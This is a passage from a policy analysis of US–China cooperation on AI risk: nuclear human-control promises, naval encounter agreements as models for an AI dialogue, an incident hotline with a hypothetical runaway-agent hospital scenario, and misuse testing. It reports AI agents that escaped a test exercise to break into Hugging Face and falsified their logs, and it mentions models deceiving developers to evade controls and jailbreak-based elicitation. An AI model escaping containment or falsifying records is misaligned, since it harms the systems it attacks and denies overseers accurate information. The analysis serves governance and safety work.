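The most workable interpretation is that a human sets the target, area and duration of an operation and can stop it. A US bill published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would similarly require operators to keep a way to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The drone swarm could meet that standard, but the missile shield could meet it only nominally, since a person would have almost no chance to intervene within 90 seconds. China also faces pressure to act quickly. Kitsch Liao of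 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders on either side could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime.

### Why the nuclear promise needs little trust

Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems to check whether a human or an AI makes launch decisions. Biden and Xi could still promise to keep humans in control because keeping the promise was in each side's interest. If Washington secretly let AI decide when to launch, an accidental war would become more likely, and Beijing would only increase the danger by doing the same. A limit on the power of AI models is different because a government that cheated could gain a lead.

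A government may still consider automatic retaliation if it fears that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The temptation is greater for China, which has the smaller arsenal, and could grow if American missile defences improve. The promise is therefore most likely to hold while both sides are confident that their leaders and weapons would survive a first strike.

The Lima statement seems to have required little of either government and changed little, because it promised what both would do anyway. Neither government announced that it had removed a system or changed a procedure because of the statement. The statement probably had little influence on the American law of December 2024 either, since Encode had worked on the provision with committees in both chambers of Congress.

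But in making the promise, Xi accepted wording he had previously been unwilling to accept. GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reported that the agreement came after months of resistance. Beijing may have been bargaining, or may have worried that a small statement would lead to demands for wider nuclear arms control, but it is unclear from the reports which. Officers and engineers who object to a dangerous system can now cite a commitment by their own president, although it's hard to know how much weight that would carry, especially in China's military.

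The promise has also been useful as a starting point for negotiation. Sun calls it a "solid foundation" for managing the risks of military AI, and Camp and Bachman suggest using it to open official talks. Starting from a sentence that Xi has already accepted is easier than asking him to accept the whole idea. The promise needs no inspectors and gives away no technology, so this benefit makes it worthwhile, as long as nobody mistakes it for a limit on AI in NC3.

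### How the two governments could strengthen it

The easiest improvement would be a text that both governments publish in English and Chinese. For the nuclear promise, Trump and Xi could repeat the Lima sentence in their own names. For the Shenzhen understanding, Beijing would first have to confirm that it covers military decisions. Officials produced almost identical wording on the AI dialogue in September, so drafting is not the main obstacle. A text would show whether the two sides mean the same thing, but it could still leave "major" and "involved" undefined.

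A short list of tasks that neither side will give to AI would add more. Sun proposes breaking nuclear weapons systems and conflict scenarios into steps, finding the risks at each, and agreeing on red lines. The list could begin with deciding to launch, checking that an order is genuine, and retaliating without a living person's approval. American law and the Senate draft already contain language for the first two. Target selection would be much harder to include, since the Senate committee declined to ban AI from it even for American forces. The most valuable addition would be a rule requiring trained officers to assess any warning of attack, using evidence from more than one kind of sensor, before it reaches the leader. This would let both sides use AI to improve detection while keeping someone in Petrov's position.

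The two militaries could also exchange their general rules for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, without describing particular systems. This would help each side understand what the other means by human control. Washington would risk less, because Congress and the Pentagon already publish much of the American position. Beijing is more secretive, and Sun expects mutual transparency about nuclear forces to be difficult in the near term. A first exchange could use only public documents, with each side answering questions about its own.

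Extending the promise to other strategic weapons would be the most ambitious step. Sun suggests covering systems "with high deterrence potential", which experts would first define in Track II talks. These could include long-range conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and missile defences, which both militaries have strong reasons to automate. Covering Golden Dome would require Washington to accept a limit on a system it is building partly against Chinese missiles. Present relations are unlikely to support that, whereas a joint text and a short list of banned nuclear tasks would not require either side to give up a weapon it has said it wants.

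## What do the sea and air encounter agreements teach about narrow accords?

The American and Chinese militaries agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air, and in 2014 they added rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. These accords have given officers a reason to keep meeting, but there is little evidence that they restrain either military when its government wants to apply pressure. An AI dialogue could copy much of their format, but it would lack two advantages. Ship and aircraft crews can usually see what the other side did, and they take orders from their governments.

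### How the four agreements work

| Agreement | Who meets | How often | What they review | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | American and Soviet (now Russian) navies | every year | how both sides apply the rules | rules of conduct |
| MMCA, 1998 | American and Chinese military delegations | every year, plus working groups | topics both sides accept | a commitment to consult |
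| US–China rules of behaviour, 2014 | the MMCA delegations | at MMCA meetings | the past year's encounters under the rules | nothing in law |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium | every two years | no separate US–China review | nothing in law |

The 1972 agreement grew out of dangerous encounters in the late 1960s, when American and Soviet ships bumped into each other and aircraft made threatening passes. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted two years later. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to practical discussion away from political attention.

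Under the agreement, crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges. Ships that shadow others must keep a safe distance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and shares information about incidents through naval attachés in the two capitals. The first review meeting led to a 1973 protocol in which both sides promised not to simulate attacks on each other's non-military ships.

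The text of the MMCA, *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998), provides for meetings of two to three days, which the countries host in turn, but contains no rules for captains or pilots. An admiral or general leads each delegation. Expert working groups study particular problems and report back, and the two sides can arrange a special meeting about a specific concern. They sign a summary for release but keep the details of their discussions private. Either government can leave on three months' notice.

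The two countries struggled to hold even a yearly meeting. The U.S. Department of State (2002) called the April 2002 session the third annual meeting, although the agreement was by then more than four years old. Military contacts had suffered after NATO mistakenly bombed a Chinese embassy in 1999 and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.

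In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol aircraft, which pushed Washington to seek results on rules of conduct before Barack Obama met Xi in November, according to The National Interest's *MOUs*. *When Eagle Meets Dragon* records eight weeks of negotiations, with five week-long meetings between military working groups. The defence ministers then signed two memoranda, one on rules of behaviour and one on giving notice of major military activities. Both are non-binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China*.

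The preamble to the rules in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) refers to international law that already applied to both countries, including the regulations for preventing collisions at sea. In September 2015, the two militaries added an annex on encounters between aircraft through a supplement to the memorandum (U.S. Department of Defense, 2015).

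The annex gives pilots a lot of discretion. They should follow its rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as quoted in The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015). CIMSEC's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* objects that "should" is weaker than the legal duty both countries already had. The annex also encourages but does not require pilots to communicate, and it lets each side apply its own national rules on safe separation. Two pilots could therefore disagree about whether a pass was dangerous and both claim to be following the annex.

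The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea is a separate, multilateral document that nearly two dozen Asia-Pacific countries adopted in China in April 2014 (Marshall, 2014, *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines*). It is essentially a phrasebook and a list of courtesies for ships that meet by chance. A draft that Reuters obtained included green, yellow and red flare signals, a list of English terms, and a statement that the document was "not legally binding", according to gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts*. The code advises commanders against aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at another country's vessel (Naval Technology, *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts*).

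### Did the agreements make encounters safer?

The US–Soviet agreement has the better record. John Lehman, then Secretary of the Navy, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He was defending his own service's agreement and gave no figures in that remark. But in 1983, when US–Soviet relations were dangerously tense, he had said that relations between the navies were "getting better rather than worse", which a general improvement in relations cannot explain. Other navies evidently saw some value in the idea too. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

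The US–China record is worse. In October 2023, nearly nine years after the two countries agreed on rules of behaviour, the Pentagon said it had documented more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

The earlier decade in the Pentagon's figures includes years before and after the 2014 agreement, so the figures can't show whether the rules helped at first. The Pentagon also decided which intercepts counted as risky. Beijing objects to the American reconnaissance flights, and more flights would create more opportunities for intercepts. Still, a rise this large makes it hard to argue that the rules restrained Chinese pilots.

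In August 2022, China also suspended the MMCA talks, where the two sides reviewed the rules, over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The talks did not resume until April 2024. In June 2023, a Chinese warship cut across the bow of the American destroyer USS Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait. The Center for Maritime Strategy found this ironic because Xi had once championed the agreement meant to prevent such incidents. The rules still applied, but the two navies had no scheduled meeting at which to discuss the incident.

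American commanders reported fewer risky intercepts after Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023. The improvement began about five months before the MMCA meetings resumed, which suggests that the leaders' decision to calm relations mattered more than the meetings. It also suggests that many of the earlier intercepts were deliberate pressure rather than mistakes by pilots.

Rules of this kind are much better at preventing mistakes than at stopping deliberate aggression. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings told reporters that the multilateral code was designed to avert accidents by "reckless or somewhat overly assertive navy captains", according to NDTV (2015). In the same report, Bonnie Glaser, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that an aggressive operator could simply ignore the US–China rules. The number of accidents the rules have prevented is unknown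 because avoided collisions can't be counted.

The agreements have done better at keeping the two sides talking. They have met twice a year since April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. After a working group in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, they met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. The delegations reviewed how both sides had applied the rules of behaviour over the past year and chose topics for their 2027 working group, according to the Global Times (2026).

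The Shanghai session shows that the routine works when relations are good. It is weaker evidence of how the routine would work in a crisis, because the leaders were publicly promoting stability that same week. The MMCA failed a harder test in 2022, when its meetings were suspended. But neither government ended the agreement, so officers could return to the same format in 2024 without negotiating a new agreement.

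Talking has some value even when conduct doesn't improve. Shared rules give each side a standard for judging the other's behaviour, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that departures from that standard can serve as an early warning. It also cautions that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. The MMCA is open to that criticism because its discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a complaint at one meeting changes anything by the next.

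### What an AI dialogue could copy

The MMCA's most useful feature to copy is that it does not try to settle the larger dispute between Washington and Beijing over what foreign militaries may do near China's coast. According to China Daily, the Chinese navy repeated after the Hawaii meeting that it opposes "freedom of navigation" operations and close-in reconnaissance. The November meeting went ahead anyway. The equivalent disputes in AI are over export controls and access to American models, and MacCarthy and Schonander want both kept off the agenda. Each government could keep objecting in public while its experts discussed how an agent had escaped from a test.

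Fixed dates would also help, since the September texts set none beyond November. Under the MMCA, a side that cannot take part must notify the other in writing. A similar clause for AI would not force either side to attend, but it would at least require a side that missed a meeting to explain why. Choosing the next meeting's topics before the current meeting ends, as the delegations did in Shanghai, makes it easier to meet again.

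AI talks would also need to include the engineers who test models, monitor agents and shut them down when something goes wrong. The US Indo-Pacific Command described the Shanghai talks as "operator-to-operator", meaning they involved people who run ships and aircraft, and these engineers are the equivalent for AI. Few of these engineers work for the trade and finance ministries that led the New York talks.

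These engineers would need specific cases to discuss. They could review the Hugging Face break-in and ask how the agents got out of their exercise, when staff noticed, and what would have happened if the target had been a Chinese hospital. Officials would probably learn more from this than from exchanging general statements about loss of control. The MMCA's confidentiality rule would make the discussion easier, because neither side would have to admit a mistake in public.

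### Why AI incidents are harder to review

When a warship cuts across another's bow, both crews see it, and both usually have radar tracks and video, so each side can check the other's account without an inspection. The main evidence of an AI failure may sit on one company's servers, while the other country sees only the damage, or nothing. The agents in the Hugging Face case also falsified their logs. Naval agreements have trouble with hidden activity too. According to a Department of the Navy instruction, the 1972 agreement covers submarines only while they are on the surface.

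Governments also have less control over AI developers than over their navies. An admiral who accepts a rule in Shanghai can have it sent to every ship in the fleet, but nobody at an AI dialogue could do the same for OpenAI or DeepSeek. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* doubted that an alert system would work well without private companies.

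Extending maritime rules beyond the navies has proved hard. In 2015, Obama and Xi committed to developing norms for their coast guards as well. Six years later the two countries had developed none, even though coast guards are government services and the naval rules could have served as a model. Private companies that compete with each other and operate in many countries would be even harder to include.

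Severe AI incidents that cross borders are also much rarer than encounters between American and Chinese forces, which happen often enough for officers to compare one year with the next and notice a pattern. A yearly review of AI incidents might have one case to discuss, or none. Officials could lose interest, and they would struggle to tell whether their work had reduced the danger. The group could also review smaller failures and near misses, but companies and governments have less reason to disclose an accident that nobody else noticed.

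AI officials would also lack the kind of shared law the navies could build on, which had covered for decades who gives way and what a signal means. The United States and China have no agreed definition of an AI incident, and they would have to write one before they could review how well anyone had responded to an incident.

### Does the MMCA fit as a model?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has proposed an AI dialogue based on the MMCA. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides see a benefit. In the proposed dialogue, the two sides would write shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards.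 A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels, including the MMCA, would deal with military AI in the physical world.

Godek and Elmgren's proposal deals sensibly with several differences between ships and software. It makes defining terms one of the dialogue's functions, which the navies hardly needed to do, and it includes industry, which a purely military forum would leave out. Phasing in the work would let the two sides start with public information before sharing anything sensitive.

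The argument from precedent is weaker. The MMCA talks have lasted for decades, but one side was able to stop them for twenty months over an unrelated dispute. Much of their success depended on both governments seeing a benefit, which a well-designed meeting can't guarantee. The two governments' shared interest in limiting AI risk is newer and less certain than their interest in avoiding mid-air collisions.

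The MMCA is also a poor guide to who should run an AI dialogue. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recommend that civilian agencies host the incident channel, because military institutions may be especially vulnerable to political disruption. The Pelosi episode supports this recommendation. It is compatible with Godek and Elmgren's plan, which uses military channels only for military AI, but the civilian part of that plan would copy the MMCA's format without its institutions.

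The sea and air agreements are the best model for routine exchange and the weakest for review after an incident. Two meetings a year, a short agenda, and working groups that report back would need little trust and no inspectors. A review would depend on what companies had disclosed to their own governments and what those governments were willing to share. The first review should therefore cover an incident whose main facts are already public, such as the Hugging Face break-in. China would clearly be interested in the answers, and the United States could discuss the public facts without revealing how the models work.

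## How would a channel for AI incidents work, and would it be answered?

The two governments can review past AI incidents at scheduled meetings, but they need a channel for warnings about incidents still under way. It could be simple, with two civilian offices, staffed day and night, sending each other short factual messages. Getting information to send and getting a reply would be harder. No federal law requires American companies to tell Washington about a serious AI incident, so the government may have nothing to send. Beijing has a record of ignoring calls when relations are at their worst. The channel would probably work for an accident in a calm month, but a reply would be less likely during a crisis over Taiwan, when a warning would matter more.

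The two governments have settled only the outline. Bessent added in a November speech that each country would give notice of incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

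Elmgren and Koh of IAPS have published the fullest design for an AI incident channel. They propose making it bilateral, because two parties are easier to coordinate than many, and voluntary, so that neither side takes on an enforceable duty. They would house it in civilian agencies, formally recognize it, provide for its renewal, and keep it in routine use.

### What counts as an incident?

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Elmgren and Koh define an incident strictly, as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, is misused or compromised, or behaves unexpectedly, and endangers life or property seriously enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model whose performance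 gradually declines, and hostile acts that one government attributes to the other.

Other experts would set different thresholds. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Three events would trigger one immediately, even if nobody had yet been harmed: a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's trained parameters, or a developer losing control of its system.

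The two best-known agent incidents of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and the breach of an Australian health data portal, show how much the choice matters.

| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in | Australian portal breach |
|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh: danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Probably not | Probably not |
| Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent in either country | Yes | No, because Australia is a third country |
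| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Probably not |
| Gomez and colleagues: loss of control, even without harm | Yes, or at least an alert | Probably an alert |

A channel with the strict definition would probably have gone unused all year. Triolo's trigger would have covered the break-in, but it could produce too many notices once agents are common, because some will wander into badly protected websites without doing any damage.

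Waiting for a catastrophe before using the channel would make agreement easier but defeat the purpose, because the other side would already know by the time an agent had caused one. The two countries could probably agree on what a catastrophe is. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines a catastrophe as at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, which is consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters.

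Gomez and colleagues offer the most useful approach for a warning line, borrowed from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. They would reserve it for events where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. An AI agent loose in a foreign hospital's computers meets all three conditions. It meets the third because the developer can see the agent but only the hospital can see its computers failing.

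Gomez and colleagues also applied their criteria to ten incidents in a tabletop-style exercise. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign. However, the criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though it was a near miss. Because the team chose both the criteria and the cases, the exercise is better at showing where the criteria fail than how often they would fail.

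A sensible first rule would require immediate notice when an agent that its developer cannot stop is inside the other country's hospitals, power grid or banks, or when a frontier model's parameters have been stolen. The two countries could report smaller failures and near misses in a regular exchange, where officials might notice that several minor incidents have the same cause.

### From the first alarm to the first message

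The developer will not always be the first to notice an incident. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Bessent's formula, in which each country reports on its own models, would therefore have produced no notice for at least a week. The channel has to carry questions as well as warnings, so that a country under attack can ask whether the other side recognises the activity.

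Once a company knows of an incident, it has to tell someone in its own government. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with CAISI supplying the technical knowledge. The State Department already runs the American end of a nuclear notification line with Russia, and CAISI works with the main developers. On the Chinese side, Elmgren and Koh would pair the Foreign Ministry with the CAC, or let the CAC lead so that a message reaches technical staff immediately.

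Officials then decide whether the incident crosses the agreed threshold. This should take minutes, which is a reason to keep the list of triggers short. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident involved nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

Elmgren and Koh would limit the message to technical facts and keep blame and intelligence out of it. They propose a standard template, which could draw on existing ones such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. A first notice needs to state what the system is doing, where and since when, whether anyone has stopped it, what the other side should disconnect, and when the next message will come. It should also include what the sender doesn't know.

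Incident reports sent quickly are less likely to be accurate. In slides published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The easiest solution is to send a short notice within hours, marked as provisional, and a full account some days later.

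The slides distinguish three activities that discussions of a hotline often merge. Information sharing is a continuous exchange that helps everyone learn, incident reporting is formal notice to an authority, and incident response is containing the damage. Elmgren and Koh use this distinction in a three-tier framework that sets when the two sides use the channel and how it operates in each case. They say "notification" instead of "reporting" because "reporting" suggests a legal duty.

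Response is the easiest of the three to neglect. Notifying the other side doesn't stop an agent, and the Forum warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to act. After the first message, engineers on both sides would need to speak directly, shut the agent out, and confirm that no copies were still running. Both sides could review the case later in their regular dialogue.

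### What would each government learn from its own companies?

A government can't pass on what it hasn't heard, and both governments have gaps in what their companies must tell them.

| Rules | What developers must report | What the government may not learn in time |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "critical safety incidents", including some losses of control | the theft of a model, until someone suffers harm |
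| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | safety incidents, within about 72 hours | what happens in the first three days |
| US federal rules | nothing | whatever a company keeps to itself |
| Chinese rules | serious incidents involving general-purpose AI | failures that officials lack the access or skill to recognise |

The state reporting laws are weaker than they look. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, lists the theft of a model among the incidents that California developers must report. But Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53 a theft counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer often cannot see what thieves do with a stolen model, so it may never learn that it must report the theft. SB 53 does require developers to report a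 model that deceives them to get around its controls, even if no harm results. State laws also send reports to state officials first, while the office that would contact Beijing is federal.

The US federal government has no equivalent. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, notes that bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to notifying regulators or meeting a deadline. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report breaches and hacking, but it is not a regulator.

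CAISI therefore relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI to evaluate their models, according to the Asia Society. Delo puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In April 2026, the White House also forced out a new head of CAISI who had been in the job for four days. The office would need more money and steadier leadership to answer Beijing at any hour.

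China has more rules and more power over its companies than the United States. As of July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. According to *AI Incident Reporting*, a draft Chinese regulation of December 2023 proposed giving organisations one hour to report cybersecurity incidents in the top three of four levels.

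Beijing's problem is making sense of the reports. Delo describes oversight split among the CAC, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work in private institutes that cannot order a company to give them access to its models or internal logs. China might therefore hear about an incident within hours but not understand it. The US government has people who would understand such an incident, but it has no right to be told about it.

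Elmgren and Koh want to start now even though they know both countries' reporting systems are underdeveloped, because building the channel will take time and a fully mature reporting system may come too late. That seems right, as long as Beijing understands that an American "no report" would be weak evidence that no incident had occurred.

### A hospital network, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and the agent gets into the network of a hospital in Wuhan. Suppose also that the channel is open and both sides use it well.

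| Hour | What happens | What one side tells the other | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent leaves its test environment and enters the hospital's network | Nothing, because nobody has noticed | |
| 2 | The records system fails and surgeons postpone operations | Nothing | |
| 4 | Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented American servers | Beijing sends times and network addresses, and asks whether an American AI system is responsible | How it traced the traffic, and which other hospitals have the same weakness |
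| 5 | CAISI starts calling developers | Washington confirms receipt, says it doesn't know, and promises another message at hour 8 | Which companies it is calling |
| 8 | A developer finds the agent in its logs and stops it | Washington says that a company's agent got in during a test, that no government agency ordered it, when it stopped, and which machines to isolate | The model's design, and any technique the hospital doesn't need to know to protect itself |
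| 24 | The hospital restores its records | Beijing confirms that the traffic ended at the stated time, and Washington lists what the agent touched | Patients' data, and anything either side learned by spying |

The message at hour 5 contains almost no information, but it may be the most important one because Beijing learns from it that someone is awake and looking into the incident, and when to expect more.

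Suppose Washington says nothing. The developer is still reading its logs, its lawyers want to be certain before they call anyone, and no federal rule requires them to hurry. Even the 72-hour deadline in New York's law would leave Beijing without an answer for three days. Officials there can see that a hospital is disabled, that traffic came from American servers, and that Washington hasn't answered their question. The silence could mean that Washington doesn't know, that it knows and is checking, or that it ordered the attack. The hospital's logs wouldn't show which explanation was right, and officials responsible for national security would have to prepare for the worst one.

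Experts have already raised with Chinese counterparts how hard it would be to prove that an AI incident was an accident. A participant in a Track II dialogue on military AI told DefenseScoop (2024) that if one side's system destroyed something or killed someone, the other would normally assume it was intentional. The participant said a military could not prove otherwise unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency, and called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times preview of the talks, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

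The suspicion would be at least as strong if the agent were Chinese and the hospital American. In December 2026, American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI tool to breach US government agencies, an accusation China denied, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. A Chinese notice about a runaway agent sent then would have reached people who had spent the month investigating the suspected breach.

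The timetable in the table is optimistic, since OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find that its agents were probably responsible. In a more realistic timetable, Washington would send "we don't know yet" for days. Beijing would find that less and less convincing, but it would still be better than silence, particularly if Washington reported what CAISI had ruled out in each message.

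### What happened when the phone rang before

Elmgren and Koh review how the existing emergency lines between Washington and Beijing have performed. American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after the collision near Hainan. The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, went unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. China never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled other military talks in protest at Pelosi's visit, and the link became useless as part of the same protest.

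The telephone link would be a poor choice for AI incidents even when relations are good, because each call requires 48 hours' notice. In the Wuhan example, the two sides would first speak a day after the hospital had recovered.

In both 1999 and 2001, Chinese citizens had died and the Americans were calling to explain. China's leaders may have wanted to decide how strongly to react before talking, or may have feared that taking the call would look like accepting the explanation. A notice that an American agent had crippled a Chinese hospital would arrive in similar circumstances, so a channel that depends on a conversation is likely to fail when it is needed most. Written messages are more reliable, because an engineer at the CAC could read which machines to disconnect even if the Foreign Ministry had orders not to reply.

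The usual contrast is with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow established under a 1987 agreement. Al-Sayed (2026) writes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that both centers still operate around the clock. She presents them as a model for an AI channel, provided that Trump and Xi avoid the original's limitations.

The centers have had routine work, which the Chinese hotlines lacked. Arms control treaties required the two countries to notify each other of missile tests, movements and inspections, so staff on each side got used to sending and receiving messages. No US–China treaty would produce such traffic for AI, so the two governments would have to create it with a daily test message, a monthly exchange of closed cases and near misses, and an occasional drill based on something like the Wuhan example. Regular non-emergency use would do more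 for the channel's survival than any of Elmgren and Koh's other conditions.

They also suggest copying the nuclear centers' leadership structure. A State Department official directs the American center, with a senior military officer as deputy. An AI version could have a State Department director and a deputy from CAISI.

Routine use of the channel would make an answer more likely but couldn't guarantee one. Duty officers at the CAC would presumably acknowledge an ordinary notice without asking their superiors, and an accident involving a private company gives Beijing less to protest about than an American bomb does. But a government that wants to show anger can order its duty officers to stop replying. The United States should plan to keep sending notices even if Beijing reads them and doesn't answer.

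### Would the line be abused?

Elmgren and Koh expect American critics to worry most that China will demand concessions for joining the channel, as it has for other bilateral mechanisms. They reply that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both believe they need it. They see signs of this belief in Washington, where Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model prompted more interest in oversight, and in Beijing, where Xi has warned of technology escaping control.

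The reply holds for opening the channel but less well for keeping it open. Bessent defended the channel as a move from "opaque to more transparency", according to War on the Rocks, and neither government's published list mentions a concession in return for it. Beijing would gain leverage later, when it could stop answering to punish Washington for something else. The best protection is to make the channel useful to China every month, so that China would lose something by closing it.

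False reports are harder to deal with. A government could blame a deliberate intrusion on a runaway agent, which would give its hackers more time. Excluding hostile acts from the channel doesn't help, because a government that lied about the attack would never call it hostile.

It helps to ask the sender for facts that the receiver can check. If the sender says when it will shut the agent down, and the traffic stops then, the receiver knows that the sender controls the agent. This doesn't prove the intrusion was an accident, because a spy agency could do the same, but it ends the damage and leaves the receiver free to investigate. A notice is no reason to stop defending a network, and a government that used the excuse repeatedly would soon lose credibility.

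Both sides risk giving away intelligence when they use the channel. A victim that asks for help shows what it can detect and where it is weak, and a sender may reveal how capable its company's model is. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Elmgren and Koh's limits on content work well for the first notice, because the other side already knows that its own hospital is failing, but less well during the clean-up, when engineers would need to know exactly how the agent got in.

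Companies may be the most reluctant participants. A developer that expects CAISI to forward its reports to Beijing has a reason to report less, which would damage American oversight as well as the channel. Washington could reduce this fear by promising to send only what the victim needs to protect itself, to leave the company's name out of the first notice, and to show the company the text before sending it. The company's review would need a time limit of perhaps half an hour, so that its lawyers could not delay the notice.

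## Can the two sides share biological and cyber misuse test findings safely?

Misuse tests can reveal a danger before anyone has used a model to do harm, whereas an incident channel carries warnings after something has gone wrong. Washington and Beijing could safely tell each other which dangers they test for and how they run the tests. They could also share whether a particular model failed, but with more care. They should withhold the test questions and the techniques their testers use to get dangerous answers, since these could make a person or another model better at causing harm.

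### How a misuse test works

Testers first write questions or tasks. CAISI has a private set of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking and another of sensitive biology questions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes both sets without printing the requests or questions. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The testers then try to get the best performance out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. A model can fail because it lacks the skill or because the testers asked badly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower even on high-school mathematics problems without a short prompt from Z.ai about how to set out its answers. For dangerous tasks, testers may also switch off a developer's filters, give the model tools and a large computing budget, and try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its refusals. A good elicitation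 method works on many tasks, so attackers and rival companies would want it.

Different kinds of test scores are easy to confuse. CAISI's biology score measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. A knowledge test does check the answers. On one virology test, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6%, while people averaged 22.6%, according to a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, which Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation. Neither kind of score measures uplift, because neither compares people who have the model with people who don't.

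Measuring uplift takes an experiment with volunteers. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), Christina Knight and Scott Singer describe one type, the wet-lab proxy study, in which a harmless experiment can stand in for the dangerous one. Testers place people with different levels of expertise in a secure laboratory and measure whether those with a model's help work faster or more accurately than those using only published literature.

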